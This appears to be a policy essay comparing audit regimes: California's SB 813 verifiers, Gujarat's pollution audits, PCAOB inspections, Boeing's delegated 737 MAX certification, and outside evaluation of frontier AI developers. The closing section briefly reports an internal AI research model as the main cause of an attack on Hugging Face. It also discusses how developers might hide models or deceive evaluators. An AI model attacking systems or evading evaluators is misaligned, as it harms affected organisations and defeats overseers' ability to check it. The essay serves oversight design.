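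As of June 2026, California's SB 813 would have created a seven-member state commission to publish two levels of standards, one for complying with state law and a more demanding one for best practice. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have the expertise to judge AI in fields as different as healthcare, finance and cybersecurity, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

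The law signed on 9 September assigns the work to the Government Operations Agency, which must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It does not include the commission or the two levels of standards.

| | 2025 draft with the presumption | Law signed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves verifiers | Attorney general | Government Operations Agency |
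| State-backed certificates for models | Yes | No |
| Effect in a lawsuit | Court presumes the developer took reasonable care | Audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case |
| Length of approval | Three years, renewable | No fixed term |
| Approval can end because a certified model caused significant harm | Yes | Not a listed ground |
| Approval can end because the verifier's methods are obsolete | Yes | Not a listed ground |

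Elsewhere, certified companies may still get a legal benefit. Weil reports that Connecticut's 2026 AI law creates a pilot with up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it.

### How an IVO gains and loses its status

California's law defines an IVO as an auditor with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system or model and in choosing the measures for that assessment. The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the application requirements. An applicant must submit its qualifications, evidence that it meets the agency's criteria, and the benchmarks, technologies and methods it plans to use. It must also supply any documents the agency needs to check that the application is accurate.

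When it writes the criteria, the agency must consider at least whether an organisation can assess risks, has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest, and is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may accept a market-rate fee from a company it assesses, but the fee may not depend on the result. This rule prevents the most direct conflict of interest but doesn't remove Weil's concern, because a developer that pays the same fee for a bad result can still hire a different IVO the next year.

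The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's status. These have to take account of:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in the application, audit reports or required disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- inadequate documentation
- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence
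- cybersecurity lapses

Most of these grounds concern how an IVO behaves, not whether its assessments turn out to be right. Suppose an IVO applies its published method correctly but misses a danger, and the model later helps someone carry out an attack. If the IVO had certified the model, the 2025 draft would have let the attorney general revoke its licence because of the harm. Under the law as signed, the agency would probably have to argue that the failure cast doubt on the IVO's competence to revoke it. This is fairer to a competent verifier that was unlucky, but it moves the law away from Hadfield and Clark's central idea of judging private regulators by outcomes.

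Losing its designation may do an IVO little harm, because the law doesn't require developers to hire one and gives no immunity to those that do. The penalty L in the deterrence condition p × d × L > G is then mainly damage to the IVO's reputation. L would grow if customers, insurers or other laws began to require designated IVOs.

### Registering auditors, and the governor's order

A companion law, AB 1405 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, applies to AI auditors more widely. From 2029, they must register with the state. The law also sets rules on conflicts of interest, the contents of audit reports and record keeping. CIO Dive describes its standards as covering independence, transparency and integrity. Auditors need to register to do the work, but IVO status is an optional mark of expertise in assessing risk.

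SB 813 defines audits narrowly, as examinations of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An earlier draft covered whether the AI itself met minimum requirements for safety and reliability. Under the narrower definition, an auditor could find that a developer has a sound procedure for testing models without finding out whether a particular model is safe. An IVO should be able to carry out the crash test that Fathom's author described, but neither SB 813 nor any designation under it requires a developer to order one.

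California also requires few audits that these auditors could carry out. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported in July that the state had enacted no requirement for independent AI audits, although several bills, including SB 53, had contained one at some stage. Business groups opposing AB 1405 said that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent". The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and what standards they must apply.

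It makes sense to regulate auditors before making companies hire them, but few organisations will invest in becoming good auditors if they expect no customers. Illinois may provide some customers, since its annual audits of large frontier developers begin in 2028.

Governor Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26 moved up deadlines for setting up this system and raised the idea of stationing IVOs on site at AI companies. An on-site IVO could notice a skipped test while there was still time to run it, whereas a visiting auditor might discover it months later. But the IVO's staff would work every day alongside the people they were assessing, which could make them reluctant to report a problem.

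California does not appear to have designated any IVOs yet. In November, Newsom recommended that the state set baseline safety standards, which would restore something like the lower level of standards that legislators removed from SB 813. Without such standards, two IVOs could use very different tests on similar models, and the agency would have trouble judging which was too lenient.

### Whether California can re-check an audit

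SB 813 lets the agency examine an IVO's credentials but gives it no clear power to repeat the IVO's work. Suppose an IVO reports that a model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, after a test that most experts would consider too easy. The agency sees the IVO's general methods in its application, and each year it receives a summary of those methods and a description of any changes in the IVO's funding or governance. It might still not learn that the test was too easy, because the annual report does not have to include results for any client and the IVO may redact trade secrets and security details.

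If an employee or a rival complained, the agency could go beyond checking credentials and consider whether the IVO had ignored appropriate standards or misrepresented something in its audit report. But the agency would probably need the test records to prove the complaint. Under the law, poor documentation can be a reason to suspend an IVO, and IVOs must keep the unredacted versions of their submissions for five years. The law does not expressly let the agency demand the records of an audit, enter a developer's premises or order a second test. The record-keeping rules in AB 1405 should help preserve the evidence, but someone would still have to examine it.

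A victim's lawyer may sometimes be the first to examine an auditor's work. Under SB 813, an audit counts as relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm from AI if it followed a standard identified under the law. If a developer relied on its audit, the other side could then question how the auditor had done the work. This could reveal a poor audit, though only after the harm had happened.

The FRONTIER Act is stronger on this point because it provides for back-checks of a verifier's findings. California's agency might be able to do much of the same without a new law. It writes the application requirements for IVOs, so it could try to make access to audit records a condition of IVO status and then have outside experts repeat a random sample of tests. An experiment with pollution auditors in India suggests that such back-checks can make auditors more truthful. The agency would still need the developer's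 permission to test a model, so it could require IVOs to include that permission in every contract they sign.

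## What happened when auditors were themselves checked

Illinois will let AI developers choose and pay their own auditors, and California lets its verifiers accept fees from the companies they assess. Most audit markets work this way. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment that tested an alternative with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. In American accounting, companies still choose and pay their auditors, but a public board inspects the auditors' work.

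### How factories in Gujarat bought their audits

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat began requiring factories likely to pollute heavily to submit an audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

Despite safeguards that looked strict, the regulator thought the audit reports were too unreliable to use for enforcement, so it barely reviewed them. It recertified each audit team every two years and could strike off an auditor that filed inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

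Audit prices suggested that the regulator was right. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (then about $480) on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

### The experiment

The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under a new system for the 2009 and 2010 audits and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

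- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever it reported.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

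The colleges held a different class of licence, so they never competed with the auditors for these plants.

The researchers also needed to know the true pollution at plants under the old system. Near the end of the second year, they sent the same colleges to a sample of those plants, without telling the auditors that this might happen. About six months after the last audits, they measured emissions at plants in both groups.

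### What the auditors reported, and what the plants did

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for particles in smoke and that 73% of plants were just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The colleges found that 59% of the plants exceeded the limit and only 19% were just below it. The table gives approximate figures for all pollutants together.

| Readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
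|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end them. Its auditors still reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

The result does not seem to be due to more honest firms volunteering for the new system. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Comparing each firm with itself, Duflo and colleagues found that firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants in the new system.

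The plants also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings varied), mostly through cleaner wastewater. But this average depends partly on a few very dirty plants, and it falls to 0.11 if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance.

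Almost all the improvement came from the worst polluters, probably because of how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant emitted more than ten times the limit. Accurate reports gave a plant a reason to clean up only if it expected the regulator to act on them.

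The researchers estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, though they call these numbers "far from definitive".

### Which part of the package worked

The experiment cannot show how much each part contributed, because every plant in the new system received the whole package. There were too few plants to test the parts separately, and some of the parts would probably have failed on their own. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent its readings. If plants had continued to choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have stayed valuable even with back-checks. In terms of the deterrence condition, p × d × L > G, the package reduced the gain from leniency (G) and raised both the chance of a re-check (p) and the amount an auditor could lose (L).

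Auditors in the new system were already reporting more pollution in the first season, before accuracy affected their pay. Their readings then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect, unless something else changed at the same time.

The bonus alone was probably not enough to make auditors do the work properly. Doing so cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per audit than inventing the readings, while dropping from the highest pay to the lowest meant losing only 17,500 rupees. Auditors who did the work were probably also afraid of losing future assignments or their licences.

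Another finding is more relevant to AI laws that let developers choose their auditors. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently re-checked became more accurate at plants under the old system, but not at plants under the new one, where back-checks were already routine. Duflo and colleagues think these auditors had realised they might be checked at the old-system plants too. If so, back-checks can help even when the client chooses and pays the auditor, but this evidence is tentative and does not come from random assignment.

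Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015, along with double-checking of their work and a predetermined fee, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. India's national audit rules of August 2025 also provide for random assignment, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. A legal critique, Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, warns that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility. In a permanent scheme, the people who double-check the auditors might also start colluding with them, a danger that a two-year experiment could easily miss.

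### How the United States inspects its accountants

Before Enron collapsed in 2001, American accounting firms largely reviewed one another's work. Congress responded to the collapse with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator, also wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly. Congress did not adopt this requirement, and it let companies continue to choose and pay their auditors.

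The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. In 2025, its staff examined parts of 780 audits at 143 firms, according to *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026). They examined about 64 audits at each of the Big Four (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC). According to CAalley, the law requires inspections but sets no minimum number of audits to inspect.

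Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the share they find deficient does not represent all audits. They mainly read the auditor's working papers to check whether the auditor collected enough evidence for its opinion, and do not audit the company again. In these figures, a "deficient" audit is one where the auditor lacked that evidence, even if the company's accounts were correct.

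| Type of firm | Deficient in 2024 | Deficient in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four, US firms | 20% | 8% |
| Other US firms outside the global networks, inspected yearly | 52% | 18% |
| Smaller US firms outside the global networks | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign members of global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |

The Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, says in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that the falling rates show firms are making meaningful progress. It also says that inspection findings are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm.

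### Better audits or gentler inspectors

The Big Four's deficiency rate was 12% in 2020, rose to 26% in 2022 and 2023, and has since fallen to 8%. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37% to 5% in two years. BDO and Grant Thornton, two large firms outside the Big Four, had much higher rates in 2025, at 34% and 33%, according to Flook (2026), in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*.

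*Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), an essay on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, estimates the odds that the Big Four's latest improvement was due to chance at one in 14,000. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been 14% to 17%. The essay suggests that the board or the SEC may have removed findings at the firms' request, but calls this explanation speculative. A firm can dispute a draft report before the board and then ask the SEC to review the final one, and both steps are confidential.

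Greater leniency toward all firms would not fully explain the figures, because the PCAOB found slightly more deficient audits at foreign members of the global networks. American firms may have improved, or inspectors may have become more lenient mainly with them. The rise after 2020 may likewise reflect a change in inspections, since audit firms have argued in private that inspectors had begun to count minor errors. The deficiency rate depends on both the quality of the audits and the strictness of the inspectors, and the public has no independent measurement to separate the two. The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, says the board is trying to find out what caused the latest results.

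Academic studies avoid this problem by using other measures of quality. Probably the most useful is Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), a study of foreign auditors of US-listed companies. Some governments let the PCAOB inspect these auditors, and others refused. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated profits.

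This is fairly good evidence that the prospect of inspection makes auditors more careful. But governments that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways, and an auditor that issues more warnings may be more cautious without being more accurate. Nobody could check these audits against the companies' true finances, the way the colleges in Gujarat could check audits against actual pollution.

### Sanctions and the board's weak position

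A deficient audit does not automatically lead to a fine. The PCAOB publishes its findings without naming the client, and keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm corrects them within a year. In serious cases it can fine auditors or bar them from the work. According to Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity*, the board imposed $83 million in penalties over audits while Erica Williams chaired it from January 2022 to July 2025, which was 76% of all such penalties in its history. The total is therefore about $109 million over 23 years, or less than $5 million a year.

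Enforcement has since fallen. The PCAOB and the SEC began 39 cases against auditors in 2025, a third fewer than in 2024, according to The Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025 Amid Leadership Turnover* (2026). The PCAOB imposed 98% of that year's penalties before Williams resigned in July.

According to Canadian Accountant, she left at the apparent request of the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins. The SEC appoints the board's members, approves its budget and, since a 2010 Supreme Court ruling, can dismiss members at will. The House of Representatives voted in 2025 to abolish the board, but the Senate removed that provision from the bill. The SEC then replaced all but one of the members and cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million. The SEC (2026) says the cut does not reduce the importance of the board's mission and that its oversight of the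 board protects businesses from excessive burdens.

The new board is also reviewing how it inspects firms and which parts of a delayed quality-control standard are unnecessary, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026). Some of these changes may be sensible. But Congress protected the inspectors from the accounting firms far better than from the government, which can replace the board's members and shrink its staff without changing the law if it wants fewer findings.

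### Assigning auditors or inspecting them

| | Gujarat's new system | US accounting |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Researchers, at random | The client |
| Who pays | A central pool | The client |
| What the checker does | Repeats the measurement | Reads the auditor's papers |
| Strongest evidence | A randomised experiment with independent readings | Comparisons between countries, with indirect measures |

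Gujarat's approach removes much of an auditor's reason to please the client, while American inspections only make it riskier to do so. The evidence for Gujarat's approach is also stronger. Accounting may need to adapt it, though, because a financial auditor may need years to learn how a large company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in such fields could be assigned for more than a year. They also think that audit firms have more reason to protect their reputations when there are only a few of them, but that recent American history shows this is not enough without oversight.

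An AI regulator could assign auditors and pay them from a fund that developers finance. It would have far fewer auditors to choose from than Gujarat, where 42 firms took part in the first year. If only three firms were competent to audit a frontier developer, and one had a consulting contract with it, random assignment would be a choice between the other two. The regulator would also need to know what a thorough audit costs, since too low a fee encourages auditors to skip work.

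Having few developers makes back-checks easier, since a regulator with five annual audits could re-check all five instead of a random 20%. But it could not look for suspicious patterns across hundreds of reports, like the cluster of readings just below Gujarat's limit.

A harder problem is that AI evaluations have no known correct answer to check against. If an auditor reports smoke at half the legal limit and a college measures twice the limit a few days later, the regulator has good reason to suspect the auditor. But if two teams disagree about whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, one may simply have asked better questions. A back-check could still establish whether the auditor ran the test it reported on the right version of the model, and whether the scores were genuine. This would catch fabrication like that found in Gujarat, but not an honest test that was too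 easy.

In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu and colleagues surveyed audits in finance, health and environmental regulation. They similarly concluded that audits are unlikely to make AI developers accountable unless governments also attend to how the audit system is designed.

Duflo and colleagues mention a design that Rahman proposed in a 2012 theoretical paper, in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes what the monitor is watching and sees whether the monitor reports the change. Gujarat's regulator didn't need to do this, because pollution varies by itself and the colleges could measure it, but the design might suit AI better. A certifier could test national regulators with a model that has a hidden dangerous ability, and a regulator could test AI auditors in the same way, because it would know the right answer in advance.

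## Aircraft safety checks delegated to Boeing

In American aviation, the manufacturer's own employees do much of the safety checking on behalf of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whereas Illinois will require AI developers to hire an outside auditor. Investigators studied the aviation arrangement closely after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

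### How Boeing's employees act for the government

The FAA must certify an aircraft's design before American airlines can fly it, and it has delegated part of that work for more than 50 years. It used to appoint individual engineers inside the companies. In 2005 it created a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which it fully introduced in 2009. Under ODA, the FAA authorises a company, which selects the employees who will represent the agency. These representatives review tests and analyses and decide whether a design meets federal rules. They legally act for the FAA, although Boeing pays them.

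The FAA relies on Boeing employees for these checks because Boeing has far more engineers and knows its own aircraft better. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a blog post in favour of delegation, counts roughly 400 certification engineers at the FAA and at least 40,000 engineers at Boeing. The FAA office that oversees Boeing had 47 employees when government auditors examined it, according to World of Aviation.

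The delegation programme was supposed to let the FAA hand over routine work and keep anything new or critical to safety. In 2013, the agency delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification tasks (32%) to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%), according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

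### How the flight-control software became more powerful

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and their position made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail. MCAS relied on a single external sensor, although the aircraft had two of that type.

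In the original design, MCAS could move the stabilizer by about 0.6 degrees at a time. In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a version that also worked at low speeds and could move it by 2.5 degrees. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing did not re-evaluate the system after this change or analyse what would happen if parts of it failed. The chief project engineer, who approved the change, told the committee he had not known that MCAS used only one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

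The FAA knew even less. It eventually delegated the approval of MCAS to Boeing as well, according to a 2019 New York Times investigation. The table shows the House committee's findings on what information reached the agency.

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What the FAA knew |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic" | No evidence that Boeing told the agency |
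| June 2013 | Employees planned to describe MCAS as part of an older system, to avoid extra certification and training | No evidence that the representative who agreed to the plan told the agency |
| March 2016 | Managers approved the more powerful version | Officials who let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual did not know about the change |
| June 2016 | A representative raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor readings | The representative did not tell the agency |
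| August 2017 | Boeing reported to a supplier that an alert for conflicting sensor readings did not work on most of the aircraft | Boeing did not tell the agency until after the first crash |

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push down the nose of Lion Air flight 610 more than 20 times. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond to such a malfunction within four seconds, but most 737 MAX pilots did not know that MCAS existed.

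That December, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, another faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and the crash killed all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

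A government review found that the FAA's steps after the crashes were consistent with its own risk assessment process, according to HSToday. But the FAA had not updated the guidance for that process in more than a decade (Airlinerwatch, 2023). Its compliance was therefore weak evidence that the process protected passengers.

### Information that stayed inside Boeing

Boeing was not required to give the FAA the simulator result, and at least four Boeing representatives knew about it but did not pass it on. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure acknowledge in their report that some of the representatives' omissions did not break FAA rules. An auditor who checked only for rule violations might therefore have missed some of the most important omissions.

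In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department worth more than $2.5 billion, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of the pilots of fraud in 2022.

The missing information also affected what the FAA chose to delegate. Gates (2021) reports in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that the agency relied on Boeing to identify significant changes to the aircraft, and that Boeing did not list MCAS. This reliance made it hard for the FAA to recognize the riskiest work and keep it for itself.

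### Pressure on the people who acted for the FAA

Boeing had a large financial reason to play down MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots switching from the previous 737. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and had an option on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and $391 million on this contract alone.

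The FAA's penalties were much smaller. In a 2015 settlement over other safety and quality problems, Boeing paid $12 million and risked another $24 million if it did not improve. A $36 million fine would not have outweighed a $200 million gain even if the FAA had been certain to discover the violation.

In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey does not show how often pressure changed a decision. Some representatives spoke up. One raised concerns about MCAS in June 2016, but his colleagues dismissed them and he did not take them to the FAA.

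### An agency that could not judge the work

The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, according to a 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general. Withheld information was only part of the reason, as FAA offices also communicated poorly with one another, and the engineers who oversaw Boeing struggled to balance oversight with their own certification work.

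In 2015, the inspector general had already found that the FAA could not determine how many people it needed to oversee its delegates, and that the problems the FAA found were often minor, such as paperwork errors. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, three unions warned that a planned reorganisation would cut FAA engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60%. The unions also doubted that later spot checks would catch unsafe designs.

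FAA managers sometimes overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing, including over rudder cables on the 737 MAX and lightning protection on the 787. This problem was closer to regulatory capture than to a lack of skill, so hiring more engineers would not have been enough.

### What Congress changed in 2020

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law in December 2020. It kept delegation but addressed each of these failures.

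Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. For design features whose failure could be catastrophic, the FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will react before delegating approval. Had this rule applied to MCAS, the FAA would have had to check the assumption that pilots would respond to the system within four seconds.

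The FAA must also approve each new representative a company selects. The law prohibits interference with representatives' work and protects manufacturers' employees who report safety problems. It authorised more money to recruit engineers and other specialists, and set up an expert panel to review the safety culture of companies like Boeing.

In February 2021, an audit by the inspector general found that Boeing's system still did not ensure that representatives were independent. The audit came too early to judge the law's effects. The FAA accepted all 14 of its recommendations, but two remain open, including one to update the rules on adding new technology to old designs.

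The expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit of representatives, which reduced the opportunities for interference. However, the company could still retaliate against representatives through decisions about pay and furloughs. At some point between September 2023 and February 2024, a Boeing employee who wanted to keep to the delivery schedule pressured a representative to approve a 737 MAX, even though the representative had found that it did not meet the standards.

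The FAA (2025) proposed fines of $3.1 million for this and hundreds of quality violations, and said it had used its maximum legal authority. That is a small fraction of the price of one 737 MAX. The law made the FAA more likely to find out about pressure, but its fines are still too small to deter a company of Boeing's size.

### The power to sign off finished aircraft

The FAA took back only part of Boeing's delegation, the power to issue airworthiness certificates. These certificates confirm that a finished aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA withdrew this power for the 737 MAX in November 2019 and for the 787 in February 2022, after repeated production defects.

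A final inspection could not have prevented the MCAS crashes, because the dangerous software was part of the approved design. A careful inspection might have caught the faulty sensor alert, because the approved design included a working alert and Boeing delivered about 200 aircraft without one.

FAA officials tried to return the power to Boeing in August 2023. The inspector general criticised the attempt because it lacked objective criteria, according to View from the Wing. Problems found in 737 inspections were increasing, and the decision on the 787 was based on only three inspections.

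In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had not put back four bolts. The FAA was issuing every 737 MAX airworthiness certificate itself when Boeing delivered that aircraft, but it did not catch the mistake. Interior panels would have hidden the missing bolts by the final inspection.

From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some of the aircraft in alternating weeks. The agency found similar production quality whether Boeing or FAA inspectors had issued the certificates. On 20 July 2026, it returned to Boeing the power to issue certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, according to the FAA (2026). FAA inspectors will continue to audit the factories and will spend more time on the earlier stages of production.

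The comparison was a much better basis for the decision than three inspections. If Boeing's inspectors had been lenient, they would probably have reported fewer problems in their weeks than the FAA's inspectors did in theirs. But the FAA's announcement includes no figures, and Boeing's inspectors knew the agency was comparing them with its own. The pollution auditors in Gujarat became more accurate when they expected re-checks, so Boeing's inspectors may become less careful now that the alternating weeks have ended. The FAA could guard against this by issuing a random sample of certificates itself.

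### Ending delegation or supervising it better

Supporters of delegation point to aviation's safety record. In 2018, the FAA reported that passenger deaths on US commercial flights had fallen by 95% in 20 years, relative to the number of passengers. Manufacturers' employees had done much of the certification throughout that period.

However, the US figures exclude both 737 MAX crashes because they happened to foreign airlines. The FAA also did not fully introduce the current form of delegation until 2009, so the record mostly supports the older system, in which the agency appointed the engineers itself. Boeing developed the 787 and the 737 MAX under the newer programme, and authorities later grounded both, but two aircraft are too few to show that the programme was the cause.

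The case for ending delegation is that a company under financial pressure will not always judge its own work honestly, and the FAA may not notice. But in 2019 the agency's acting head, Dan Elwell, told the Senate that the FAA would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. If that is a yearly cost, it is about $2.20 for each of the 811 million passengers on domestic flights in 2019. The bigger obstacle would be finding 10,000 people with the right skills, many of whom already work for manufacturers.

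A 2019 review by the FAA, NASA and aviation authorities from other countries found that extensive delegation does not by itself compromise safety if the regulator stays sufficiently involved, but that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently. This seems right to me. The 737 MAX case is strongest as evidence against letting a company decide what its regulator needs to know, and the FAA could have required disclosure without taking over all of Boeing's tests.

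Hadfield and Clark cite Boeing as an example of underfunded oversight. More funding would have helped, but a larger FAA office could still have missed the redesign of MCAS if Boeing had no duty to report it. A regulator could likewise miss changes to an AI model if the developer tested only an early version. It could require developers to report later changes and repeat the affected tests before release, even if it left the testing to them.

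## Outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies

A regulator that leaves testing to an AI developer still needs someone to check whether the developer tested the right model and reported the results honestly. This is hard for auditors in Illinois, private verifiers in California and the EU's AI Office because most of the evidence is inside the company. A few outside organisations have begun to collect it there. The most prominent is METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could escape human control. METR works at the companies by invitation, so the companies have a lot of influence over what it sees.

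### What an evaluator needs to see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access to a model as any customer. They could send it requests and read the answers. Such tests can show that a product gives dangerous help, but not what the model would do if someone got past its filters. To estimate the worst case, an evaluator needs a version without safeguards. For some questions, evaluators also need the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), a view of its internal activity, or permission to train it further.

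Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that evaluators often get too little information, time and access to the model. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, so a developer could offer a week with the public version and argue that this was enough.

Company records can reveal models the company hasn't disclosed. Suppose a developer's chips did 100 units of work last quarter, but the projects it described to an evaluator account for only 70. The other 30 may reflect poor bookkeeping or an undisclosed training run, and the evaluator can ask which. Incident reports and minutes of release decisions show how the company handled problems it knew about. Interviews help the evaluator judge how far to trust these documents, for example by revealing whether the person responsible for safety has ever delayed a release.

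The evaluator must also confirm that the version it tested is the one people use. A developer can change how a product behaves by loosening a filter or connecting a new tool, even if the model stays the same. One check is to send the same requests to the tested version and the public product and compare the answers. If the product sends 10% of requests to a different model whose answers are easy to recognise, a batch of 50 requests would miss that model about 0.5% of the time (0.9^50). If it sends 1%, the batch would miss the model about 60% of the time.

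An outsider cannot run this comparison on models that only the company uses. OpenAI says an internal research model was the main cause of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the EU's duties to report incidents and secure a model begin only when the model goes on the market, which this one never did.

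### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for describing how much confidence an audit deserves. They range from the first level, where the auditor mostly believes what the company says, to the fourth, where the auditor assumes the company may be trying to deceive it.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it cannot detect | Estimated cost |
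|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks; several versions of one model, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safety policies | Abilities that are hard to bring out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Months; partial view of the model's internals, test logs, staff in several departments | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
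| 3 | Years; all models, processes and relevant staff | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

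In January 2026, the authors thought auditors could already work at the first level and might reach the second by mid-year. They considered the third very difficult and the fourth infeasible at the time, but thought both might be possible in 2027 with heavy investment.

In the earlier example, a developer tests only an early version of a model and releases the finished one without filters. A level 1 auditor would probably accept the company's word that the difference didn't matter. A level 2 auditor would compare the two versions, repeat some of the tests and ask staff how they had decided on the release. A level 3 auditor could review the decision as the company made it. Level 4 is for a developer with enough money and skill to falsify the records.

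Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the most advanced. Both levels are better at finding mistakes than fraud. This is a serious limitation because some auditors in Gujarat invented readings and Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA.

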